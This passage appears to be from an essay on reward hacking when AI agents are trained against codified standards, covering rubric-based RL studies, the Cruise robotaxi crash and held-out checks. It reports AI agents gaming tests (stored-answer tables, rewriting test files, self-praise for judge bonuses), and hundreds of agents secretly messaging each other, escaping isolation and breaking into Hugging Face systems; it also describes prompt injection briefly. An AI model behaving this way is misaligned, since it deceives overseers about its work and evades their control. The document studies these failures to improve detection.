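Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide the closest recent evidence on clause-like rewards in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models on medical and science questions, each with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". A second model, the checker, decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Each criterion is therefore pass-or-fail, and the reward can't exceed 1.

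The researchers compared a weak checker with a strong one and kept the rest of the training the same. They measured both against a panel of three leading models that played no part in training. The weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of the checker's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. They also tested the medical agents on HealthBench, an outside benchmark with criteria written by doctors.

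| Measure | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| New credits wrongly given, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits wrongly given, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score before training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Highest HealthBench score | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

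With the weak checker, the outside score peaked less than halfway through training and then fell, while the checker's own score kept rising. The agent lost 19% of its gain, based on the scores Mahmoud and colleagues report, although they put the loss at a quarter. It still finished well above where it started. A small KL penalty during training did not prevent the decline.

The 65% refers only to newly credited criteria, so it doesn't mean that most of the reward was false. Part of the rise could also occur because an agent that stops improving earns few genuine new credits, so the checker's random mistakes make up a larger share of the new ones. This effect can't explain the fall on HealthBench. The pattern was also much the same when the researchers repeated the weak-checker medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of seven billion.

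About a third of the false credits went to answers that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. Others went to answers that implied the required claim but never stated it, or that were on the right topic but lacked the specific fact. The strong checker made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many. Many clauses in real standards combine several conditions, so developers would be wise to check each condition separately.

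A better checker did not fix flaws in the rubrics. After training with the strong checker, judges given the medical rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but judges from the same three models without the rubrics preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the judges without rubrics rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

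The rubrics help to explain this, because criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. An agent that adds another paragraph may satisfy another criterion, and it loses little reward if the paragraph is wrong. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose with it.

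However, the judges without rubrics had instructions to score conciseness and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they biased the judges against the kind of answer the training encouraged. On the HealthBench questions, the same kind of judges rated the trained model only 0.24 points lower overall. HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, most of which reward inclusion, so its scores may overstate how much either agent improved.

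The study is also limited by its small models, its single training run per set-up, and its use of models rather than doctors as judges. Its rubrics are not codified standards, since each was written for a single question and no outside body revised it after accidents. The findings about checkers should still apply to standards, because a clause needs a checker too. But a standard may well have the opposite imbalance. The CWE lists only things to avoid, and many traffic rules are prohibitions, so agents trained on them are more likely to do too little, such as leaving a car parked or writing an empty program, than to say too much, as in the overlong medical answers.

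Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a way to decide when to stop training without using an outside panel. They had the agent write an answer with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write that answer with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the agent learns what the rubrics reward. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end of training. In the medical runs with the weak checker, stopping where the difference was smallest lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward was highest.

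Developers could try the same test with the clauses of a standard, which would be far cheaper than hiring experts throughout training. But the test measures how well the agent has absorbed the criteria, so it can't detect missing ones. With the strong checker, researchers following the test would have continued training almost to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

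### Whether current training is light

One defence of imperfect rewards is that light training keeps an agent close to sensible behaviour, which the weak-checker experiment supports only in part. At the first measurement, 39% of new medical credits were already wrong, yet the HealthBench score kept rising for many more steps. The agent gamed the reward even under light training, but for a while its real improvement outweighed the gaming.

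That period may be short. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which concerns models that generate images, reports that the proxy score and the true objective typically agree only briefly before quality can start to decline. It also points out that a KL penalty can slow real improvement and that early stopping can leave an agent undertrained. For example, ending a car's training before it games the reward could also end it before the car learns to brake on ice.

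Many developers no longer try to keep a model close to its starting point during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away, as an optional part of the usual method for language models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two projects from 2025 that trained large models to reason without this penalty. One team argued that a model need not stay close to its starting point if moving away improves its reasoning. Dagda and colleagues also trained their most successful driving model without a penalty for leaving its starting point, although its reward penalised departures from the demonstrations.

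Omitting the penalty doesn't prove that optimisation was strong. Gao and colleagues left it out of most of their reinforcement learning runs and still saw a clear period of improvement, partly because their training method limits how much the agent changes at each step. A short run without a penalty can change an agent less than a long run with one. But developers who remove the penalty to let an agent change more are not relying on weak optimisation for safety.

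Their choice makes most sense when the checker is nearly perfect and the reward covers most of what matters. One of the 2025 projects used rule-based rewards for reasoning. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a correct answer is most of what anyone wants. A check for one clause of a standard can be nearly perfect and still cover little of what matters. A search for gets() stays reliable under almost any amount of training, because the agent can satisfy it only by not calling the function, but the program may still be insecure in other ways, or useless.

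A KL penalty can't add what the reward leaves out. The *Wasserstein* paper calls it a "last-resort hedge", because the agent still maximises the same flawed proxy, only within a smaller range of behaviour. The car rewarded only for keeping its distance may still drive too slowly, even within a small range.

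## Failures that no past incident has recorded

Training an agent more lightly can't add a clause that nobody has written. A standard based on past incidents may say nothing about a hazard for any of three reasons:

- The hazard is too rare to have happened yet.
- People know about the hazard, but no standards body has codified it. Officials described the shortage of lifeboats in 1886, for example, 26 years before the Titanic sank.
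- The hazard was impossible while people did the work.

A hazard that only machines can cause has zero probability on a human trip, so even a record of a billion human trips will contain no instance of it. It therefore needs a different remedy from a rare hazard, which more experience will eventually reveal, or a known hazard, which drafting standards faster will address. Real accidents often involve more than one of these three kinds of hazard.

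### A car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged her some 20 feet (6 metres).

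The company hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find out why the taxi had moved again, and Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with a Californian regulator. Exponent traces the movement through these steps:

1. The laser sensors used to locate the impact could see only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane.
2. The software therefore recorded a side collision, although the front bumper had hit her.
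3. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. After a side collision, the car was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop there.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it drove on.
5. The car detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others, and stopped. The software never identified a person underneath.

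Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible rule, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise had also already been heavily criticised for stranded taxis that blocked traffic. The manoeuvre was meant to reach the industry's "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so another response may be safer.

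Exponent identifies the root cause as the car mistaking the collision for a side impact. But the mistake did so much harm because the rule let the car act on it immediately. Remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already dragging the woman. If the car had been required to wait for them, the same mistake would have left her trapped but probably not dragged. Koopman recommends such a brief wait, and says a car should establish where everyone is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. Waiting could delay an ambulance if the car is blocking it, but after a collision that risk seems worth taking.

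Exponent also concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Human drivers therefore rarely need a rule about checking under the car, and a developer who copied the rules written for them would not have found one.

The existing rules did cover another part of the crash. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep the pedestrian safe. The taxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would leave the lane in time. She did, but then stopped in the next lane, where the other car hit her. If training had enforced the crosswalk clause, the taxi might have been going slower when she landed in front of it.

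Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case", and the company kept its other taxis running. The exact sequence was certainly rare, but cars will misjudge what they have just hit in many other situations, and a developer could have tested for that kind of error without imagining this crash.

### What drafters take for granted

Traffic rules leave out motives that human drivers already have, such as wanting to reach their destination. At least four other human traits also help standards work, though the standards don't mention them.

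The Cruise car most obviously lacked common sense. Reaction time mattered too. Exponent cites research in which most drivers took up to 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard ahead. A rule for human drivers hardly needs a minimum wait after a collision, because no person can assess the damage and set off again in a twentieth of a second.

Human fatigue limits the harm a badly chosen task can do. An employee with an impossible assignment will eventually complain, go home or give up, so few workplaces have rules about when to stop trying. An AI agent may continue for as long as its developer pays for the computing time.

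Fear of punishment makes a small penalty more effective. A driver who tailgates risks a fine, but also a criminal record and the loss of their licence, whereas an agent risks only a deduction from its reward. Fear doesn't always improve behaviour, though, as when the driver who first hit the woman in San Francisco fled.

Losing some of these human traits, such as fatigue, is an improvement. A developer can see that a clause about rest breaks no longer applies, but unwritten assumptions are harder to find. One way to find them is to ask of each clause what would stop a person who obeyed it from still causing the harm it is meant to prevent. If the answer is a human trait, the reward needs a substitute for that trait.

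### Agents that found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. It had given each agent its own task and intended to keep most of them isolated from one another and from the internet. But hundreds of them worked together and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Together the agents did things that none could have done alone, often because some ran experiments that risked their own tasks but gave the others useful information.

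A safety test that examines one agent at a time can badly underestimate a group that shares what it learns. Suppose a break-in takes three steps, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of working out any one of them. One agent alone succeeds once in a million attempts. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is only 0.07%. If they share each step as soon as one of them finds it, the chance is

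(1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰)³ = 99.7%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why rules written for isolated agents may fail once the isolation does.

The Hugging Face incident had some precedent. Students collude in exams and criminals work in gangs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first reached the internet through a type of software flaw that the CWE already lists. But no human workforce consists of hundreds of near-identical workers who find each other within hours, share everything they learn and carry on for days. One of the investigators wrote an essay for Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A specialist's surprise suggests that the attack was hard to foresee, though it is weak evidence that nobody could have foreseen it.

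The agents' unusual persistence also played a part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Some of the tasks were impossible. Human test-takers seldom need a rule that rewards them for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, but OpenAI now plans to reward agents more often for doing so.

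METR's investigators had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, and their data left out a small part of the activity. The exact counts may therefore change, but the conclusion that hundreds of agents worked together doesn't depend on them.

### When the fault is an absence

Standards for secure code also rely on a knowledgeable human reader to notice that something is missing. For example, a program that stores passwords should add a random value, called a salt, to each one before scrambling it. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPLASH* that a program without the salt still runs, returns the expected output and passes its tests.

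A rule can catch gets() by searching for the call, but a missing salt or permission check often leaves no pattern to match. Static analysers reported the relevant weakness in only 15% of working but insecure programs written by language models, and in 12% of secure ones.

A warning is therefore very weak evidence that a program is insecure. If half of the programs are insecure, a program with a warning has a 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.12), or 56%, chance of being insecure. Without a warning, the chance is still 49%. A reward based on these analysers would reward a program with a missing check almost as often as a secure one, even if the standard described the weakness perfectly.

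A test that attacks the program can reveal the gap, but Rahman and colleagues note that someone who already knows the weakness has to write it for each task. They tried to avoid this by having a language model read the finished program twice, once as a security reviewer and once as a style reviewer. For each small piece of code, they calculated

audit pressure = ln(probability under style review ÷ probability under security review).

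When code lacks a check that a security reviewer would have inserted, the code that follows becomes less likely under the security review. In one example, a program ran a formula typed by a user without first checking that it was safe. The style reviewer gave the next piece of code a probability of 51% and the security reviewer gave it less than 1%, so the pressure was above 3.9.

When a set of candidate programs included both secure and insecure ones, this method picked a secure one 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice. It ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs, compared with 9% by chance. These gains are useful, and they required no list of weaknesses. But 86% of the insecure working programs came from sets with no secure working program to pick. The method also depends on the reviewing model's existing knowledge, so it would probably miss a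 new kind of flaw.

### Measuring the delay

Prompt injection is a clear example of a hazard that was known before anyone codified it. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide new instructions in the data. A model that summarises emails might obey a sentence in one of them telling it to forward the rest. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the corresponding entry, gives enough dates to measure the delay:

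| Event | Date | Days since the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues describe attacks on real applications | 5 May 2023 | 0 |
| OWASP, a software security group, puts prompt injection first on its list of risks | 16 October 2023 | 164 |
| A security firm's employee submits an entry to the CWE | 21 June 2024 | 413 |
| MITRE publishes the entry | 19 November 2024 | 564 |

The delay was about 18 months, or longer if we count from the paper's first version in February 2023. That is much shorter than the 18 years between the Internet Worm and the entry on gets(), although the CWE didn't exist for most of that time. Nearly three-quarters of the delay came before anyone submitted an entry, so a quicker committee would have saved five months at most.

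MITRE can move faster, as it did with *CWE 1426* (2024), an entry for programs that use the output of generative AI without checking it. A working group submitted the entry on 2 July 2024. MITRE chose to publish early and add detail later, and released it two weeks after the submission. The entry was of limited use as a clause, since MITRE discourages people from using it to label real vulnerabilities (MITRE, *CWE-1426*). In 2025 the CWE Program announced one more entry for AI, on insecure settings for running a model.

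Prompt injection also remained only partly covered after publication. The paper by Greshake and colleagues is about indirect attacks, in which the malicious text comes from a third party, such as a web page. MITRE notes in CWE-1427 that such attacks might need a different entry. A developer who turned CWE-1427 into a reward would have to decide whether to include the attacks that the cited paper describes.

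### Looking for hazards in advance

Standards bodies can act before an accident happens, as the French boiler rules showed. Performance clauses and general duties set a goal, so they can cover hazards that nobody has listed. According to the Transportation Research Board, the American pipeline regulator requires operators to find and manage their own risks because pipelines differ too much for the regulator to list every danger. Some operators may treat this as a formality, and inspectors need judgement to tell whether they have.

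A goal can also miss the unforeseen hazards it was meant to cover. The collision clause in UN Regulation No 157, for example, covers only foreseeable collisions. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through a crash like the one in San Francisco "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". If developers decide what is foreseeable, the duty may cover only the hazards they have already thought of.

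Goals work better in a reward if training takes place in a simulator, because the simulator records where everyone is. A checker can then penalise a car for moving while someone is underneath it, even if the car's sensors have lost track of them. The agent learns from this penalty only if someone in the simulation ends up under a car, so developers still need a way to think of that situation.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is one way to do this. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. For every control action, they ask how it could be unsafe in each of four ways. Applied to pulling over after a collision, the questions might produce these answers:

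| The car | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| Doesn't pull over | It blocks an ambulance, or another vehicle hits it |
| Pulls over | Someone is underneath |
| Pulls over too early or too late | It moves before remote staff have looked |
| Stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps going although something is holding back a wheel |

Finally, analysts ask what could lead the controller to make each mistake. They might notice that the sensors have a poor view of anything close to the bumper. Because none of these questions requires a previous accident, STPA is the most promising of the replies for hazards that people couldn't cause, although the analysis is much easier after the crash than before it.

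The analysis can only be as complete as the diagram. A diagram of OpenAI's test as it was designed would have shown 1,200 separate agents with no lines between them. Asking about each agent's actions might have revealed many problems, but the list of actions would have left out the most important one, sending a message to another agent. To find that action, someone would have had to ask what else the agents shared.

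ISO 21448, the vehicle safety standard also known as SOTIF, covers harm from systems that have no fault. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, and Koopman cites this as a reason to look beyond faults to "functional insufficiencies", where a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Developers are supposed to find unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis and testing, then reduce the risk.

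This is sound advice, but it is addressed to developers, so a checker can't use it to score a car's next action. Developers also have to judge how much remains unknown. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good can help. If testers have logged N surprising events, and N₁ of them belong to types that occurred only once, the chance that the next surprise is of a new type is about

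N₁ ÷ N.

If a driving log contains 500 events and 40 types of event occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next event will be of an unrecorded type is 40/500, or 8%. This method works for rare hazards as long as future driving resembles the driving in the log, so we can't use a log of human drivers to estimate what a new kind of driver will do.

Faster incident reporting would help standards bodies with hazards that have already appeared, but speed wasn't the main problem in either incident. Cruise had to report to the federal vehicle safety regulator within one day and again within ten. Both reports left out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it by the morning after the crash. The company included it in a third report a month later.

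In late May, about six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the shared message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI says the managers who responded to a related security problem in early July didn't know the message board existed. Their repairs happened to erase it, and the agents built another within days.

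Even a prompt and honest incident report may leave people unsure what clause to write into a standard. OpenAI lists attempts to look up answers as a primary cause of the attack, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. These explanations overlap, but a rule against looking up answers would not necessarily stop agents from trying to learn how they are scored. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

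### Why a gap is worse in a reward

Training with an incomplete checklist can create more of the problems that the checklist misses. An inspector using such a checklist overlooks those problems but doesn't usually cause more of them. Suppose an agent works safely 90% of the time and takes one of two equally harmful shortcuts the rest of the time. The checker detects only the first shortcut. Either shortcut earns 1 point for the time it saves, and detection subtracts 10 points.

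If the developer trains with a KL penalty weighted by β, the best policy's probability for each behaviour is the original probability multiplied by exp(reward ÷ β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100%. A smaller β allows stronger optimisation.

| Behaviour | Before training | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe work | 90% | 93% | 87% | 25% |
| Detected shortcut | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
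| Missed shortcut | 5% | 6% | 13% | 75% |

Light training reduces the total share of harmful work from 10% to 7%, because it removes more of the first shortcut than it adds of the second. Stronger training makes the agent far more dangerous than it was before training. The checker finds fewer problems as training continues, so the developer also loses a useful warning. Before training, the checker catches half of all shortcuts, which might prompt someone to look for the other half, but afterwards it finds none.

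This happens only if the missed shortcut saves time. Otherwise, its share would stay close to 5%. The agent must also try the shortcut during training, so it will rarely learn to exploit a hazard that occurs once in a billion trips. A known weakness that the checker can't detect is more worrying, because an agent that writes thousands of programs will leave out the necessary check many times and be rewarded each time.

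Some developers accept this risk to avoid a different one. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a system that attacks a program and observes what it does. Its reward uses 21 detectors based on CWE entries, plus a check for crashes. A program gets the full security reward unless one of these finds a violation, even if the evidence is unclear or no attack managed to test the program.

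Le and colleagues reasonably chose this rule because repeated false alarms would train the agent to write over-defensive code that works less well. Agents trained on the FALCON reward did better on hidden tests than agents trained on two existing security rewards. But code with an unlisted weakness earns the same reward as secure code. The researchers also found that feedback can appear to work when it doesn't. In a separate experiment, a model revised its code over five rounds with advice from another model. The share of programs that the adviser rated secure rose by 16 percentage points, but the hidden tests showed no improvement.

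Training may also create a hazard that never existed in human work. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. As training went on, agents more often tried to find hidden files, probed the test's infrastructure and sent each other unauthorised messages. OpenAI says training reinforced the probing, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. It suspects the messages began because it had trained agents to cooperate on other tasks, where communication was allowed.

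METR's investigation didn't cover training, so this explanation is OpenAI's own. If it is right, the behaviour had been growing for weeks in a process the company controlled and recorded, but the reward's penalty was too small to stop it.

A gap in a reward also affects every copy of the trained agent. If an inspector overlooks one driver's bad habit, other drivers may not share it. Cruise's whole fleet ran the same software, and the company recalled 950 vehicles.

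## Checking against criteria kept out of the reward

A gap in a reward affects every copy of the trained agent, so a developer needs to find it before release. That requires a held-out check, because the agent has learned to satisfy the checker used in training. The developer can hold out either data or criteria.

Held-out data are new situations that the same checker scores, while held-out criteria are different tests of the same purpose. For the rule on following distance, held-out data might be recordings from a thousand unfamiliar roads, where the checker again compares each gap with the required number of metres. A held-out criterion might be whether the car hits the vehicle in front when that vehicle brakes as hard as it can.

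Held-out data can show that an agent has memorised its training examples, but not that it has learned to exploit the clause or the checker, because the same trick works on new examples. If a sensor overestimates the distance to dark vehicles, a car that follows them too closely will pass the check on any number of new roads. The braking test would expose the problem, since a collision doesn't depend on the sensor's reading. The test images in the Highway Code study were held-out data rather than a separate criterion, because the scores came from the same conditions as the reward.

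*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that shows the difference. A compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote this one for the C language under continuous human supervision. The work relied on a published suite of more than 900 C programs for validating compilers, and the finished compiler passes the whole suite.

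The suite checks that correct programs produce correct output. A C compiler should also reject programs that break the language's rules, which the suite would not test even with another 900 correct programs. Zhao and colleagues tried 61 rule-breaking programs, and the compiler accepted most of them, including one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two.

The compiler passed 83.3% of the 299 tests that Zhao and colleagues call held-out. But 150 of those tests came from the published suite, so they weren't held out for this compiler. If it passed all 150, as its record suggests, it passed only about 99 of the other 149, or 66%.

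### What makes a check independent

A held-out check is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to the reward's mistakes. Four conditions make this more likely:

- The agent has not seen the check during training.
- Nobody has used its results to choose between agents, settings or stopping points.
- It uses a different method from the reward, such as a staged emergency stop in place of a distance formula.
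- It is unlikely to fail in the cases where the reward fails.

A developer can verify the first three from records, but has to argue for the last, which matters most. Suppose that gamed work passes any single check with probability 0.7. If ten checks are independent, it passes all of them with probability

0.7¹⁰ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. If the checks are perfectly correlated, they always agree, so it passes all ten 70% of the time. Nine of the checks then add nothing.

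Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a shared weakness makes all ten checks agree in a fraction c of cases, and that they are independent in the rest. The chance of passing all ten is

0.7c + 0.028(1 − c).

If c is just 10%, this comes to 9.5%, more than three times the figure for independent checks. Adding more checks with the same weakness could never bring it below 7%. So a developer who already has ten checks of one kind will often gain more from one check of another kind than from ten more of the same kind.

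Language models that grade answers may share weaknesses, even if they come from different companies. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this by planting a known flaw in a reward. One judge model scored each answer against a rubric, and another added a bonus if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The agent learned to collect the bonus in six of eight set-ups, and as it did, the score without the bonus typically levelled off or fell.

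Wang and colleagues then tried the trained models on outside benchmarks. These are the results for two models that had trained on instruction-following tasks:

| Benchmark | No planted bonus | Bonus for self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers | 8.5 | 10.5 |

The self-praising model was much worse at its task, yet it scored two points higher on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may share the preferences that the agent learned to exploit. The difference could be chance, and when they repeated the experiment with medical questions, the self-praising model did worse on Arena-Hard as well as at its task. But a developer who checked the instruction-following models only with Arena-Hard would have picked the wrong one.

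### Features that work only on their own

Zhao and colleagues' work is mostly about a benchmark of 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a program that reads a common data format to about 110,000 lines for the core of an operating system.

For each task, an AI agent receives a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, most of which cover one feature each. An average of 93 hidden tests combine these features in ways the specification requires. For a database, visible tests might separately ask the program to join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test asks for all three at once. The reference solutions pass both sets, so an agent could in principle do the same. The benchmark's main measure is

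gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and hidden scores averaged 43 to 48 points under all three methods of searching for a solution.

The gap also tended to be larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it poorly predicts the gap on any particular task.

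On the C compiler task, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search method discarded that compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

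Held-out data would have been enough to expose the lookup table, because any program missing from it would fail. A database that passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones had to be checked against a different criterion. More single-feature tests might have found nothing wrong, because the database had separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't share information about its tables.

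The gap can also arise without any shortcut, because hidden tests that combine features are harder. Suppose each feature of a program works 95% of the time. The program then passes 95% of single-feature tests, but only 0.95⁴ = 81% of tests that need four features to work together, so ordinary unreliability produces a 14-point gap. Larger programs have more features to combine, which could explain part of why the gap grows with program size.

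Zhao and colleagues use the gap to measure reward hacking, but when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that didn't work together or from unusual cases the agent had missed. The gap is therefore good evidence that a visible score overstates a program's quality, but weaker evidence of what causes this.

An earlier version of the study, in an appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper, has the same difficulty. Agents tried to speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26 points after ten steps of optimisation to 58 points after 100. In 74% of cases, the kernel got faster but training did not.

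The researchers count all these cases as reward hacking. Some may have been real improvements too small to matter, since doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 1% of the running time saves only 0.5% overall. Users still care about the hidden measure, though, and by that measure much of the apparent progress was worth little.

They also asked the models to review their own work for signs of gaming. When a review followed each apparent improvement, the share of gamed results fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of scheduling and packing problems. This inconsistency is not very surprising, because a model's review of its own work is far from an independent check.

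### Telling gaming from ordinary mistakes

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compares held-out tests with other ways of detecting gaming. The researchers gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests and let them read and edit the visible tests, which made cheating easy. They held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem. They also checked for changes to the test files and had language models read the finished code. People then reviewed the solutions that any of these methods flagged.

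Three commercial coding agents produced 14 solutions that passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. The reviewers classified them as follows:

| Cause | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Gaming, such as stored answers | 7 |
| A heuristic that doesn't solve the general problem | 3 |
| A legitimate method that ran too slowly | 3 |
| A missed edge case | 1 |

A developer who treated every such failure as gaming would have been wrong in at least four cases out of 14.

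Held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. On problems with sound tests, Claude Code wrote six heuristic solutions that passed every visible test, and three of them also passed the held-out tests. A heuristic might return zero for every large input because zero is usually right. The held-out tests were a random sample of the original tests, so they left out the same kinds of input as the visible tests. If a heuristic gives the right answer on 95% of the inputs that test writers tend to choose, it has about a 60% chance of passing ten held-out tests (0.95¹⁰).

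The language models that read the code did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 flagged every case that the reviewers confirmed and raised one false alarm. Reading the code can reveal a list of stored answers even when the program passes every test.

But these results probably overstate how well the judges detect gaming. People reviewed only 27 solutions in full and spot-checked some of the rest, so they could easily have missed gaming that all the automatic methods also missed. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers have had less success with such judges on larger codebases.

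In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of gaming, because the model may have made an error. They give examples from small models that solved programming problems with up to three visible tests each.

One program had to calculate how long a game character stays poisoned after a series of attacks. Its method was general but had an ordinary bug in how it handled overlapping attacks, which the visible tests happened not to include. Another program had to find the largest divisor of n other than n itself. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the model wrote code that returned 1 for every n. It added a comment saying that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass.

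Both programs would fail hidden tests, so test results alone can't distinguish them. Khalifa and colleagues had another language model read each solution alongside the tests. The model's agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high enough to estimate how common gaming is, but individual cases still need a person's review.

The researchers avoided this problem in their main experiment by choosing a task with an exact true objective, the game Countdown, in which a player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file with its answer and the file that tested it, and it earned reward when the test passed. The researchers also checked each answer against the original numbers and target, but never used that result as a reward. If the test passed but the answer was wrong, the model must have tampered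 with something.

Several models learned to cheat by rewriting the tests, especially after training on demonstrations from a stronger model. About 1.2% of those demonstrations contained cheating. One model almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning but ended up cheating on 96% of problems. This couldn't be detected from its reward, because a rewritten test passes just as a correct answer does.

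Few codified standards have a purpose that anyone can check as easily as a sum. The cause of a failure makes little difference when a developer is deciding whether to release a program, since a program with an ordinary bug is still wrong. It matters a great deal when choosing a remedy, because an agent that makes ordinary mistakes may improve with more training on the same reward, while an agent that stores answers will probably get better at storing them.

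### Changing which criteria count

A developer can also try to make gaming harder by varying the criteria during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with medical and science questions whose rubrics averaged about 30 criteria each. At every training step, they removed a random share of the criteria from each rubric, always leaving at least three. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and they scored all 16 on the same remaining criteria so the scores stayed comparable.

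The idea is that a shortcut which satisfies one criterion will no longer pay reliably. Suppose two answers both lead the group's average by 4 points. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, and the other leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads shrink to 2 points on average. But the first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of only 1. In general,

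variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × Σ(lead on each criterion)²,

where f is the chance of removal. The training method rescales the scores within each group, so the smaller average has no effect, and what remains is extra noise for answers that depend on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

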